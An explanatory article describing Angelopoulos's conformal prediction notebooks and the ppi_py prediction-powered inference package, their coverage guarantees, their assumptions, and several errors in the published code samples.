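# Anastasios Angelopoulos's open-source tools: the conformal prediction notebooks and ppi_py

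## What are these tools, and what problems do they address?

The conformal prediction notebooks and ppi_py are two free collections of Python code for working out how far to trust a machine-learning model's output. The researcher Anastasios Angelopoulos released both with co-authors, alongside papers that set out the mathematics. The notebooks cover conformal prediction, which turns any model's predictions into sets or intervals that contain the true answer at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The ppi_py package covers prediction-powered inference (PPI), which estimates a population quantity, such as an average, from a few true labels and many model predictions.

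Angelopoulos earned his doctorate at UC Berkeley under Michael I. Jordan and Jitendra Malik, then stayed as a postdoctoral scholar under Ion Stoica. *Anastasios Angelopoulos*, a 2026 profile from the entrepreneur network Endeavor, lists him as co-founder and chief executive of Arena, which ranks AI models by having users vote between two anonymous answers. His main collaborator on conformal prediction was Stephen Bates, then also at Berkeley. On PPI he worked with Tijana Zrnic and, for the later version of the method, John Duchi, both at Stanford.

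Conformal prediction is much older than the notebooks. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, credit Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik with creating the framework between 1996 and 1999. They date the variant that most people now use to 2002. Their contribution in that paper was a tutorial with code. Angelopoulos and his co-authors introduced PPI in a 2023 paper, though it is closely related to older statistical methods. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, point out that for a simple average, a standard estimator from the missing-data literature is a special case of theirs.

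### One case or a whole population

Suppose a phone app identifies plants from photographs. A forager photographs a white-flowered plant, and the app's model gives a probability of 70% to wild carrot, 20% to poison hemlock and the rest to other species. An ordinary app would show "wild carrot", but a list of every plausible species would serve the forager better. Conformal prediction produces such a list, called a prediction set, which contains the answers that the method cannot rule out at the chosen error rate. When the answer is a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, the set is usually an interval.

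The model's own percentages are not enough to build that list, because nothing guarantees that they are right. Answers that a model rates at 70% can be correct only half the time. Conformal prediction therefore sets the size of the prediction sets by comparing the model's outputs with the truth on calibration data, which are labelled examples kept out of training. For the plant app, these would be photographs that a botanist has identified. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using a moderate number of calibration examples, such as the 500 in their first example. Their illustration uses three progressively harder photographs of fox squirrels from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. With a sensible setup, harder pictures yield longer lists, so the user can judge from the length how hard a picture is for the model.

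PPI answers a different kind of question. Suppose a school district wants the average score on 20,000 student essays. Teachers have time to grade 400 of them, chosen at random, and a computer program can score all 20,000. The teachers' grades are the gold-standard labels, meaning trusted measurements of the outcome rather than a model's predictions of it. The district could average only the 400 grades, which is valid but wastes the information in the program's scores. Or it could average the program's 20,000 scores as if teachers had given them. If the program scores essays three points too high on average, that answer will be about three points too high, and scoring more essays will not reduce the error.

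PPI uses the program's scores and corrects for the program's error, which it estimates from the 400 essays that have both kinds of score. The district can also use PPI to estimate a regression coefficient, which is the average change in an outcome for a one-unit change in something else, such as how much scores fall for each extra student in a class. In the sciences, the predictions can come from a model such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, or CLIP, which can label images. Angelopoulos and colleagues mention both models.

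Both tools can produce an interval labeled "90%", but the intervals describe different things. PPI gives a confidence interval, which is a range for a fixed but unknown population quantity, such as the district's average score. If the district repeated the process many times with new random samples, about 90% of the intervals would contain the true average. A prediction interval is a range for one student's score. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 90% confidence interval for the average from 400 teacher grades alone is about 1.6 points wide. An interval that catches 90% of individual essays is about 33 points wide if nothing else is known about them. Grading more essays will narrow the confidence interval almost without limit, but it will do little to narrow the prediction interval because students differ. A model that predicts scores more accurately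 can narrow both intervals.

### What the guarantee covers

Coverage is the probability that a set or interval contains the true value. For conformal prediction, the guarantee reads

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where X is the new input (the photograph), Y is its true answer (the species), C(X) is the prediction set and α is the error rate that the user picks. With α at 0.1, coverage is at least 90%. It is not much more than that, either. Angelopoulos and Bates also give an upper bound, which needs a small adjustment for ties. With 500 calibration examples it limits coverage to about 90.2%. The guarantee holds for any model, including a bad one, and for any number of calibration examples. A bad model pays for it with long, useless lists.

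The 90% is an average, so coverage can be much lower for some groups. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. Prediction sets that always contain the truth for group A and never for group B have exactly 90% coverage. Similarly, the forager's prediction sets could contain the truth for 90% of all plants but far less often for hemlock. This average property is called marginal coverage. Conditional coverage is the stronger property that the rate holds for every possible input, and no method can guarantee it in full generality.

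The coverage guarantee is also an average over random draws of the calibration data. A developer who draws an unrepresentative batch of photographs will get sets that contain the correct answer somewhat too often or not often enough until the next calibration. Angelopoulos and Bates say that with 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, the long-run coverage for any one batch is typically between 88% and 92%.

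The coverage guarantee for a PPI confidence interval is weaker in one respect, because Angelopoulos and colleagues prove only that coverage reaches the chosen rate in the limit, as the number of labelled examples grows. The proof relies on the estimate's random error approaching a bell curve as the sample grows. The bell curve is usually a good approximation with 400 graded essays, but it may not be with 15.

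Both methods make assumptions about the data, though not about how the model works. They usually assume that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every example comes from the same population by the same process, and no draw affects another. Conformal prediction needs only a slightly weaker assumption, exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the examples is equally likely. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, since a card that has been dealt cannot be dealt again. Exchangeability is enough because it makes the model no more likely to be badly wrong about the new plant than about any one of the calibration photographs that the botanist identified.

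Real uses often break this assumption. If the botanist's photographs all date from spring and the forager goes out in autumn, the new case differs systematically from the photographs, and 90% coverage is no longer guaranteed. Measurements over time are a common problem. Angelopoulos and Bates work through a temperature forecast in which neighbouring readings depend on one another. They switch to a version of the method that uses only recent data, but acknowledge that they cannot give a formal coverage bound for this forecast.

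PPI normally assumes that the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same population. The district satisfies this assumption by choosing the 400 essays at random. If teachers graded only essays from honours classes, the program's error on those essays might differ from its error on the rest, and the correction would then be inaccurate. PPI has variants for certain kinds of mismatch between labelled and unlabelled examples, and ppi_py includes worked examples of them, but the user has to know which kind of mismatch is present.

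### Order of release

Angelopoulos and Bates posted the first version of the *Gentle Introduction* in July 2021. The repository of notebooks followed five months later, on 25 December 2021, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Angelopoulos and Bates kept revising the *Gentle Introduction*, and the journal *Foundations and Trends in Machine Learning* published it as *Conformal Prediction* on 27 March 2023.

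The first PPI paper also appeared in 2023, and the package followed within the year. The repository was created around August 2023, judging by an index page stored in June 2024, Ecosyste.ms' *aangelopoulos / ppi_py*, which lists it as ten months old. The Zenodo research archive's entry for version 0.1.6, *aangelopoulos/ppi_py* (2023), is dated 3 October 2023 and mentions a more efficient implementation.

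Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic then wrote the PPI++ paper to fix two faults in the original method. For many quantities, including regression coefficients, the original calculation was too slow to be practical with more than two or three variables. And when the model's predictions were poor, the PPI interval could be wider than the one from the gold-standard labels alone. Because PPI++ changed the method, "PPI" can refer to different calculations in early and later papers.

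Both repositories carry the MIT licence. It lets anyone use, change and resell the code, provided that they keep the copyright notice.

### Example code and a library

A notebook is a document that mixes text, runnable code and its output. Angelopoulos and Bates attached one to each code sample in their tutorial so that readers can run the method on a real dataset. The samples are short because, once the model has produced its predictions, conformal calibration and prediction take only a few lines of Python, and the model needs no retraining.

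Someone who wants to use a notebook's method on other data copies the relevant lines and adapts them, because there is no package to install or function to call. This suits a teaching text because every step is visible. However, users are responsible for any mistakes in the code they copy, and later corrections to the original won't reach their copies.

The December 2022 tutorial, for example, has a misplaced bracket in its printed sample for checking coverage. Conformal prediction gives each candidate answer a score, which is larger when the answer agrees less with the model's prediction. The cutoff should be near the 90th percentile of the scores on the calibration data, but the misplaced bracket rounds that level up to 100%, so the cutoff becomes the largest score. With 1,000 calibration examples, the prediction sets would cover the truth about 99.9% of the time instead of 90%, and would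 be much too large. Other samples in the tutorial have the bracket in the right place. A reader who ran the faulty lines would probably notice the error, because the comment beside them gives the number to expect, but a reader who copied only the calibration line might not.

ppi_py is a library that users install under the name ppi-python and call from their own programs. To get a confidence interval for an average, the district's analyst would pass three lists to a function called `ppi_mean_ci`: the teachers' 400 grades, the program's scores for the same 400 essays, and the program's scores for the rest. The function returns the two ends of the interval. Similarly named functions handle medians and the coefficients of linear and logistic regression. The analyst never has to see the formula, which is convenient but makes the default settings important. The default error rate is 0.1, so an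 analyst who expects the 95% interval customary in many sciences and doesn't change the setting will get a narrower 90% interval.

A library also needs maintenance that examples do not, and users get the maintainers' fixes when they upgrade. The ppi_py repository has documentation for its functions and automated tests, sorted by the quantity each function estimates. Some tests draw random data and can occasionally fail even when the code is right, so the maintainers advise rerunning a failed test. They accept outside contributions, but new functions need tests, and a new PPI method needs a formal proof of validity.

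The package also has its own notebooks, which demonstrate PPI on galaxy images, ballots, plankton counts, census incomes and other data. The calculation itself is in the library.

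## What do the conformal prediction notebooks implement?

Most of the notebooks implement split conformal prediction, a variant from 2002 that keeps the calibration data separate from the training data and needs only one trained model. Full conformal prediction, an older version, uses all the data for both training and calibration, but it has to fit a new model for every candidate answer.

### From scores to prediction sets

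Suppose the plant app's developer has 500 photographs that a botanist has identified. The code first computes a conformal score for each photograph. In the simplest notebook, the score is one minus the probability the model gave the true species, so a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 0.2, and a probability of 0.05 gives a score of 0.95.

Next, the code finds a cutoff, q̂, which is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/n quantile of the scores. Here n is the number of calibration examples, and the brackets mean rounding up. This quantile is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score. With 500 photographs and α at 0.1, (n+1)(1−α) is 450.9, so the cutoff is the 451st smallest score.

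When a forager submits a new photograph, the code calculates the score each species would have if it were the true one, and keeps every species whose score is no higher than the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.85, a species needs a probability of at least 0.15 to be kept. If the model assigns 0.60 to wild carrot, 0.25 to poison hemlock, 0.10 to cow parsley and 0.05 to fool's parsley, the prediction set is wild carrot and poison hemlock.

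The same steps work for other kinds of answer once the developer chooses a suitable score. Angelopoulos and Bates stress that this choice largely determines how useful the sets are. Even scores made of random noise produce sets that contain the true answer 90% of the time, but those sets are random selections of answers, made large enough to reach that rate.

### Why the guarantee holds for any model

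The full guarantee has a lower and an upper bound:

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1)

The proof depends only on the ranks of the scores. The prediction set contains the true species exactly when that species' score is at or below the cutoff, which is the kth smallest calibration score. If the new photograph and the calibration photographs are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to land in any of the n+1 gaps around the n sorted calibration scores, including the gaps below the smallest and above the largest. It therefore falls at or below the cutoff with probability k/(n+1). Because k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, it is at least (n+1)(1−α) and less than (n+1)(1−α) + 1. Dividing by n+1 gives both bounds on coverage. In the example, coverage is 451/501, or 90.02%.

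This argument doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, and a bad model only raises the cutoff. But the calibration photographs must not be used in training, because their scores would then tend to be lower than those of new photographs and the ranks would no longer be equally likely. The upper bound also assumes that no two scores are equal, which the developer can ensure by adding a little random noise.

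With very few examples, the score that the recipe uses as the cutoff does not exist. For eight photographs and a 90% target, it would be the ninth smallest of eight scores. In this case, the proof sets the cutoff to infinity, so the set contains every possible answer. The printed code would instead pass 9/8 as the quantile level and stop with an error, because the library it uses accepts only levels from 0 to 1.

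### An extra place in the ranking

That library is NumPy, which most Python programs use for numerical arrays. The tutorial's first code sample finds the cutoff with `np.quantile(cal_scores, q_level, method='higher')`. For 500 examples, `q_level` is 451/500, or 0.902. According to NumPy's documentation, the function multiplies this level by n − 1 to get a position in the sorted list, counting from zero. Here the position is 0.902 × 499 = 450.098, and the "higher" rule moves up to position 451, which is the 452nd smallest score.

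Expected coverage is therefore 452/501, or 0.9022, instead of 0.9002. This slightly exceeds the paper's upper bound of 0.9020, but the discrepancy is harmless because the lower bound still holds. The "lower" rule would return the 451st score, as the theory requires.

The extra place matters more when there are few calibration examples. With 20 examples, the theoretical threshold is the 19th smallest score, which gives 90.5% coverage. The printed call returns the 20th, which gives 95.2% coverage and longer lists than necessary.

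The printed samples for adaptive prediction sets and conformalized quantile regression, two methods described below, have a different problem. They pass the same rule under an older argument name, `interpolation='higher'`, which NumPy deprecated in version 1.22.0 and removed in 2.4.0, so the calls now fail. Replacing `interpolation` with `method` fixes them.

### How much calibration data is enough

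Coverage varies from one batch of calibration data to another by much more than the extra place in the ranking changes it. Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution, crediting Vovk. For n calibration examples and a target error rate of α, let l be (n+1)α rounded down. Long-run coverage for one batch then follows a Beta(n+1−l, l) distribution, a bell-like curve confined between 0 and 1. With 500 examples and a 90% coverage target, its standard deviation is about 1.3 percentage points.

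The tutorial also lists how many calibration examples are needed to bring coverage close to 90% in nine out of ten batches. Getting within 10 percentage points takes 22 examples, within 5 points takes 102, within 1 point takes 2,491, and within 0.1 points takes 244,390. Making the margin ten times smaller takes roughly a hundred times as many examples. In *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, Duchi offers new arguments that split conformal methods get close to the desired coverage with high probability for the calibration data actually drawn.

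One notebook helps users check their own implementation by repeatedly shuffling the labelled examples, calibrating on one part and measuring coverage on the rest. The code saves the scores and shuffles only those, so the model does not have to run again each time. Angelopoulos and Bates give a formula for how much the average coverage should vary by chance. With 500 examples in each part and 100 shuffles, the standard deviation is about 0.2 percentage points. Leaving out the extra place in the ranking shifts coverage by the same amount, so this check could easily miss that mistake.

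### Adaptive prediction sets

The simple score produces the smallest sets on average, but Angelopoulos and Bates warn that it tends to undercover hard subgroups and overcover easy ones. In the plant app, for example, the model may spread its probability over a dozen species when a photograph is blurred, and assign the true one only 0.08. The fixed cutoff of 0.15 then removes the true species and may leave the list empty.

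Adaptive prediction sets (APS) use a score that takes the other species' probabilities into account. The code sorts the species from most to least likely and adds up their probabilities, stopping after the true species. The total is the score. If the plant is hemlock, the four probabilities above give a score of 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85.

If the model's probabilities were exactly right, the app could simply list species until their total passed 90%. Since they usually are not, the code finds the cutoff from the calibration scores as before. The printed code and the paper's equation (3) then build the list differently. With a cutoff of 0.9, they give these results:

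| Species | Probability | Running total | Printed code | Equation (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild carrot | 0.60 | 0.60 | keeps | keeps |
| Poison hemlock | 0.25 | 0.85 | keeps | keeps |
| Cow parsley | 0.10 | 0.95 | drops | keeps |
| Fool's parsley | 0.05 | 1.00 | drops | drops |

The code keeps species whose running total is at most 0.9. Equation (3) keeps those whose total is below 0.9, plus the next species, which brings the total to 0.9 or more. Angelopoulos and Bates included this extra species to avoid empty sets. If the model gave wild carrot 0.97, the printed code would return an empty set, while the equation would return wild carrot.

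Both rules keep the 90% guarantee, because the equation's list always contains the code's list. But the equation's longer lists can raise coverage well above 90%. Someone who compares list lengths from the two rules will see a difference that doesn't come from the model.

APS sets can become very long when there are many classes, because the model's tiny probabilities for unlikely classes are noisy. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) introduced a regularized version, RAPS, which adds a penalty to the scores of low-ranked classes. The repository has a notebook for RAPS, whose sets were smaller on average than APS sets in all the paper's ImageNet tests. Later work reduced the sets further. *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking* (2023) reports an average of 2.98 classes per set with its own score, against 20.95 with APS.

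### Intervals for numerical answers

When the outcome is a number, the notebooks' main method is conformalized quantile regression (CQR). Quantile regression trains a model to predict a chosen percentile of the outcome instead of its average. For a 90% interval, the developer trains the model to predict the 5th and 95th percentiles.

Only the training penalty has to change. For the 95th percentile, the penalty is 0.95 for a prediction one unit too low and 0.05 for a prediction one unit too high. This pushes the prediction up until about 5% of outcomes exceed it.

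These percentiles can be wrong on new data, so CQR calibrates them. The score is whichever is larger, the lower end of the interval minus the true value or the true value minus the upper end. Suppose a model predicts a temperature between 12°C and 18°C. If the true value is 20°C, the score is 2, because the true value is two degrees outside the interval. If the true value is 15°C, the score is −3, because it is three degrees inside.

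The code takes the usual quantile of the scores, `qhat`, and returns `[val_lower - qhat, val_upper + qhat]`. A `qhat` of 1.5 would widen the interval to 10.5–19.5°C. A negative `qhat`, which occurs when the original intervals were too wide, would narrow it. The adjustment is the same for every case, so any difference in width between easy and hard cases comes from the quantile model. The accompanying notebook uses data from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a US survey of health care use and spending.

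Another notebook uses the same survey for models that give a prediction and a single measure of uncertainty, such as a standard deviation. The score is the prediction error divided by that uncertainty, and the interval is the prediction plus or minus q̂ times the uncertainty. Angelopoulos and Bates prefer CQR where possible because quantile regression directly estimates the percentiles used to form an interval, and a standard deviation has no fixed relationship to those percentiles.

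### Coverage in subgroups

Neither APS nor CQR guarantees 90% coverage for each subgroup, so Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring it. One check divides test cases by a known feature, such as age band, and reports coverage in the worst group. Another divides cases by the size of their prediction set, so the developer doesn't need to know in advance which groups matter. If one-species lists contain the correct species 97% of the time but longer lists only 70% of the time, the app omits the correct species too often for photographs that are hard to classify.

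When the groups are known, the developer can calibrate each one separately. An app with access to the user's location could use one cutoff for woodland and another for coast. Coverage is then at least 90% in each habitat.

Class-conditional calibration gives the same coverage guarantee for each true class. The app does not know the species of a new plant, so it compares each candidate species' score with that species' own cutoff. The prediction sets then include hemlock for at least 90% of hemlock photographs, which matters more to a forager than average coverage over all plants.

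Separate calibration needs more data. For a 90% target, a class with fewer than nine calibration examples gets an infinite cutoff and appears in every set. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 500 calibration images would leave nearly all of them with too few examples. The extra place in the printed quantile call also has the largest effect in small groups. The tutorial gives formulas for both kinds of separate calibration, but no code sample.

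### When new cases differ from the calibration data

Angelopoulos and Bates describe a developer who calibrated a medical model on scans from equal numbers of infants and adults. In use, 5% of patients are infants and 95% are adults. This is a covariate shift because the mix of inputs has changed but the relationship between a scan and its diagnosis has not.

The remedy is to weight each calibration score by how common its kind of case is in the new population relative to the calibration data. An infant's score gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and an adult's gets 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. Setting the cutoff at a quantile of the weighted scores restores the 90% guarantee. But the developer must know these ratios, which are easy to calculate for two age groups and much harder for photographs, where no one knows exactly how likely each image is.

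Gradual drift needs a different approach, because the change may be unknown. The weather notebook calibrates only on a recent window of errors and computes a new cutoff at every time step. It uses temperature data from the Russian technology company Yandex and averages the predictions of ten ready-made models. Angelopoulos and Bates joined data from the models' training period to data from later conditions, which created an abrupt change in the errors. The windowed version held its target coverage in steady conditions and recovered quickly after the change. A version that used all past errors fell short of the target even before the change.

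Under drift, coverage falls below its target by at most twice the weighted average of the distances between the old examples' distributions and the new one's, with each distance measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If the target is 90% and 500 equally weighted examples each differ from the new case by 0.02, coverage is at least about 86%. Nobody can measure those distances for the weather data, so that example has no formal bound.

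The tutorial's formula for the weather cutoff also contains a mistake. It adds up the scores instead of counting how many fall below the candidate cutoff. The general formula a few pages earlier is correct.

### Guarantees for other kinds of error

Conformal risk control limits an average loss, such as the share of objects in a photograph that the predicted list leaves out. This loss is lower for a list that includes five of six objects than for one that includes none, although both fail under coverage. Any loss used must have a maximum value and must not rise as the list grows.

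The code chooses the cutoff at which the average loss on the calibration data is slightly below the target. For a 10% target, 1,000 calibration examples and a maximum loss of 1, that average is 9.91%. One notebook applies this method to everyday scenes from Microsoft's Common Objects in Context dataset. Another uses it to mark gut polyps in medical images, limiting the share of polyp pixels that the model misses to 10% on average.

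That average can meet the 10% target even when the model fails badly on some images, for example by missing every polyp pixel in one image out of ten and none in the others.

The toxic-comment notebook limits false alarms. It calibrates a toxicity-score cutoff on harmless comments only and flags new comments that score above it, so at most 10% of harmless comments should be flagged. On multilingual comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, Angelopoulos and Bates report that the system caught 70% of toxic comments, though this measured rate could change with another model or dataset.

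A 10% false-alarm rate can also give moderators a lot of extra work. If 500 of 10,000 comments were toxic, the system would flag about 350 of them, but it could flag up to 950 harmless ones too.

In the selective classification notebook, an ImageNet model answers only when its top probability exceeds a threshold, with the aim of 90% accuracy among the answers it gives. Raising the threshold does not always improve accuracy, so risk control's simple rule does not work here. The method instead calculates a conservative upper limit on the error rate at each threshold. It then picks the lowest threshold for which the limit is at most 10% at that threshold and every higher one. The guarantee can fail if the calibration data are unrepresentative, and the user sets the allowed probability of this.

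Copying the printed formula for that upper limit would be dangerous. The formula uses the binomial distribution, which describes the number of errors in a fixed number of trials, but puts an error rate where the error count should go. With 1,000 answers and a 10% chance of failure, code that followed the formula literally would put the upper limit at about 0.2% even if the model had made 300 mistakes, so the app would answer when it should abstain.

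## What does ppi_py compute, and when can it mislead?

Suppose the school district now wants to know what share of its essays would pass. Teachers have graded 100 of them, chosen at random. The computer program has marked those 100 and another 10,000 as pass or fail. For an average like this one, ppi_py computes

θ̂ = λ × (average of Ŷ on the unlabelled data) + (average of Y − λŶ on the labelled data)

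where Y is the teacher's verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), Ŷ is the program's verdict, and λ is the weight that PPI gives to the program. The second term is the rectifier, which corrects for the program's error.

Suppose the program passes 55% of the ungraded essays and 52% of the graded ones, while the teachers pass 49% of the graded ones. The program's pass rate on the graded essays is three percentage points higher than the teachers', so with λ at 1, the estimate is 55% − 3% = 52%.

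The same formula can also start from the teachers' grades:

θ̂ = (average of Y) + λ × (average of Ŷ on the unlabelled data − average of Ŷ on the labelled data)

The program's pass rate is three points lower on the graded essays than on the rest, which suggests that the teachers drew a slightly weak batch by chance. λ sets how much of that gap the code adds to the teachers' 49%. At λ = 0 it adds nothing and returns the classical estimate from the labels alone. At λ = 1 it adds the whole gap, as the original PPI did. Any fixed λ gives the right answer on average, because the gap between two random samples from one population averages zero.

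### Choosing the weight

The variance of the estimate is

λ²Var(Ŷ)/N + Var(Y − λŶ)/n

where n is the number of gold-standard labels and N is the number of unlabelled examples. This is a quadratic in λ, and its lowest point is at

λ = Cov(Y, Ŷ) / [(1 + n/N) Var(Ŷ)]

With this weight, the variance is Var(Y)/n × [1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)], where ρ is the correlation between labels and predictions. Power tuning estimates the best λ from the data.

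About half the district's essays pass, so both variances are about 0.25. If the program agrees with the teachers on about 90% of essays, the correlation is about 0.8 and the covariance is 0.2. The best weight is then 0.2/(1.01 × 0.25), or 0.79, and the estimate is 51.4%.

| Method | λ | Half-width of the 90% interval | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0 | 0.082 | 100 |
| Original PPI | 1 | 0.053 | 244 |
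| Power-tuned PPI | 0.79 | 0.050 | 273 |

The district gets the precision of 273 labels from 100, so it needs 63% fewer labels. That fits the rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which puts the reduction at about ρ², here 64%. Running the program on more essays would add almost nothing. Because of the program's errors, the effective sample size would be only 278 even with unlimited essays.

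Tuning matters more when the predictions are worse. If the correlation were 0.3, the original PPI would give a half-width of 0.098, wider than the classical 0.082, while the tuned version would give 0.078. Angelopoulos and colleagues simulated a middle case, in which each prediction is the true outcome plus noise with the same variance as the outcome. The classical method and the original PPI are then about equally precise, but a weight near 0.5 gives an estimate with half the variance of either.

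The code restricts the weight λ to the range from 0 to 1. The PPI++ paper recommends this as one option for regressions, where a weight outside the range can make the calculation intractable, but says that averages don't need it. The interval remains valid, but the restriction wastes some information when predictions vary too little. Suppose teachers' scores have a standard deviation of 10, the program's scores have a standard deviation of 4, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The best weight is then about 2. With many unlabelled essays, that weight would make each label as informative as 2.8 labels used without predictions, but the code stops at a weight of 1, which reduces this to 1.9.

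The function for p-values, `ppi_mean_pval`, leaves the weight λ unrestricted, so it can use a different λ from `ppi_mean_ci` on the same data. A result can then be significant according to one function but not the other.

Version 0.2.0 added power tuning, according to ppi_py's *Releases* page. An analysis first run in an earlier version should give different numbers when rerun in 0.2.0 or later, unless the user sets `lam=1`.

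### The galaxy example

The example in ppi_py's *Getting Started* guide estimates the share of spiral galaxies in a dataset. The code treats 1,000 randomly chosen galaxies as labelled. For the others, it uses only a computer-vision model's probability that the image shows spiral arms. The true share is 0.259, and the printed 90% interval runs from 0.232 to 0.263.

This interval is 0.030 wide, a third narrower than a classical interval from 1,000 labels, which would be about 0.046 wide. Matching it without predictions would take about 2,250 labels.

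The example selects the unlabelled predictions incorrectly. The code shuffles the galaxies and uses the first 1,000 in the shuffled order as the labelled group. It then takes the "unlabelled" predictions from the original order, with `Yhat_total[n:]`, so most of the labelled galaxies are in both groups. Using `Yhat_total[rand_idx[n:]]` instead would keep the groups separate.

In principle, overlap between the labelled and unlabelled samples matters because the variance formula adds two terms as if their samples were independent. Mozer's *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) identifies PPI with a survey-sampling method from the 1970s that deliberately averages the predictions over every unit, including the sampled ones. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), Song, Kluger and colleagues say that when labels are a small share of the data, averaging over every unit or only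 the unlabelled ones makes a negligible difference to the variance.

The line also leaves out the first 1,000 galaxies in the file, so reusing it on other data is riskier than running it here. If a file of 10,000 galaxies listed its spirals first, the share of spirals among the remaining 9,000 would be about 18% instead of 26%, and with an accurate model the estimate would have the same error. The galaxy file shows no sign of such an order, since the interval contains the true share.

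### Other quantities

The package applies the same correction to other quantities, but it does not tune all of them:

| Quantity | Weight on predictions |
|---|---|
| Average | Tuned, kept between 0 and 1 |
| Median or other quantile | Always 1 |
| Linear, logistic or Poisson regression coefficients | Tuned, kept between 0 and 1 |
| Any estimate, by bootstrap | Tuned, unrestricted |
| Class shares or counts under label shift | No weight; uses a different correction |
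| Average, by cross-PPI | Always 1 |

For a median, the code tries 5,000 evenly spaced values between the smallest and largest numbers in the data. For each value, it calculates the share of predictions at or below it and corrects that share using the labelled examples. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest value at which the corrected share is statistically compatible with 50%. Extreme values make this grid coarse. If incomes range from zero to $10 million, the grid values are about $2,000 apart. Setting `exact_grid=True` makes the code try the observed values instead. The code does no tuning for quantiles, so poor predictions can make their intervals wider than classical ones.

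Regression coefficients are the values that minimise a loss, which measures how badly a model fits. For logistic regression (yes-or-no outcomes) and Poisson regression (counts), the code minimises the loss on the true labels plus λ times a correction. The correction is the loss on the unlabelled predictions minus the loss on the labelled ones, as in the formula for an average. For linear regression, the package departs from the PPI++ paper's method. It fits one regression to the weighted predictions on the unlabelled data and another to Y − λŶ on the labelled data, then adds the two sets of coefficients. The estimates from both methods approach the true coefficients as the samples grow, but they can differ in any one sample.

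The function `ppboot` handles estimates that have no ready-made formula in the package, such as a correlation. It uses the bootstrap, which resamples the data with replacement, repeats the calculation on each resample and forms an interval from the spread of the results. By default, it draws 1,000 resamples, plus another 50 to choose λ. In *A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap*, Zrnic (2024) found that the method often performs almost identically to PPI and PPI++ where those apply, and sometimes better.

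Label shift means that the mix of classes changes but each class looks the same as before. The package's example counts plankton in images. Suppose a model recognises 90% of the plankton in the labelled images and mistakes 5% of other particles for plankton. If it then labels 30% of the particles in new images as plankton, the true share p must satisfy 0.9p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.30, so p is about 29%. The code solves the same kind of equation for any number of classes and adds a margin for sampling error. For covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes instead, users can supply weights for the examples, as in the package's census income notebook.

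Cross-PPI is for users who must train their own model on the same labels they use for inference. They divide the labelled data into several parts and train one model for each part, using only the other parts. Each labelled example then gets its prediction from the model trained without it. For an unlabelled example, ppi_py averages the predictions of all the models.

### Same population, independent model

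PPI assumes that the labeled and unlabeled data come from the same population. Song and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails, using 46,418 housing observations with prices, incomes, night-time light and road length. They made expensive homes 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to have a label, then estimated how price relates to the other three variables. Every method they tried was biased, including classical regression on the labeled data alone. Comparing the inputs of the labeled and unlabeled observations can reveal some mismatches, but not one that depends on the unseen prices.

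The model must also be independent of the labelled data. If it was trained on the essays the teachers graded, it may have partly memorised the grades. Its errors on those essays will then be smaller than on new ones, so the rectifier corrects too little and the interval is too narrow.

Song and colleagues measured this on the housing data with 90% intervals. In one arm they trained the model on 1,000 separate homes. In the other they added the 1,000 labelled homes that they also used for inference. These are the results for PPI++ over 200 runs:

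| Coefficient | Coverage, separate training data | Coverage, reused labels | Interval width with reused labels, relative to classical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 89% | 51% | 32% |
| Night-time light | 88.5% | 54% | 33% |
| Road length | 95% | 88% | 32% |

An analyst would see intervals a third of the usual width and might think the method had worked very well. Coverage was the same with and without power tuning, because the tuning step uses the same misleadingly small errors and so gives the model's predictions too much weight. When the training data included 23,000 separate homes, the 1,000 reused ones had much less influence on the model, and coverage was back above 90%.

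*Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports similar evidence from simulated data. When a tenth of the examples had labels and the model was fitted without cross-fitting, PPI had coverage of about 87% instead of 95%. Cross-fitting, which predicts each example with a model that wasn't fitted on it, brought coverage to within about a percentage point of 95%.

`ppi_mean_ci` would not warn the user, because it receives only lists of numbers and no information about how the model was trained. Using the graded essays to choose between models or to adjust one breaks the same rule.

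Cross-PPI avoids the problem, but in the housing study its intervals were about as wide as the classical ones, and sometimes wider, when the model had only the three original variables. They became much narrower once Song and colleagues added a simulated variable that strongly predicted price. Ordinary PPI++ with separate training data also improved only modestly on the classical intervals. With 1,000 training homes, its income interval was 8% narrower.

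### Small samples

`ppi_mean_ci` uses two large-sample approximations. It takes its multiplier from the normal distribution, and it divides by n rather than n − 1 when it estimates the variance. The textbook interval for small samples uses n − 1 and the slightly wider t distribution. With 20 labels and λ at 0, a 90% interval from `ppi_mean_ci` is about 7% narrower than the textbook one. With 400 labels the difference is negligible.

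Power tuning adds another problem when there are few labels, because the code estimates λ from them and the estimate is noisy. Angelopoulos and colleagues wrote that tuning is "essentially never worse than either classical or prediction-powered inference". They proved this in the limit of many labels, and their simulations were consistent with it.

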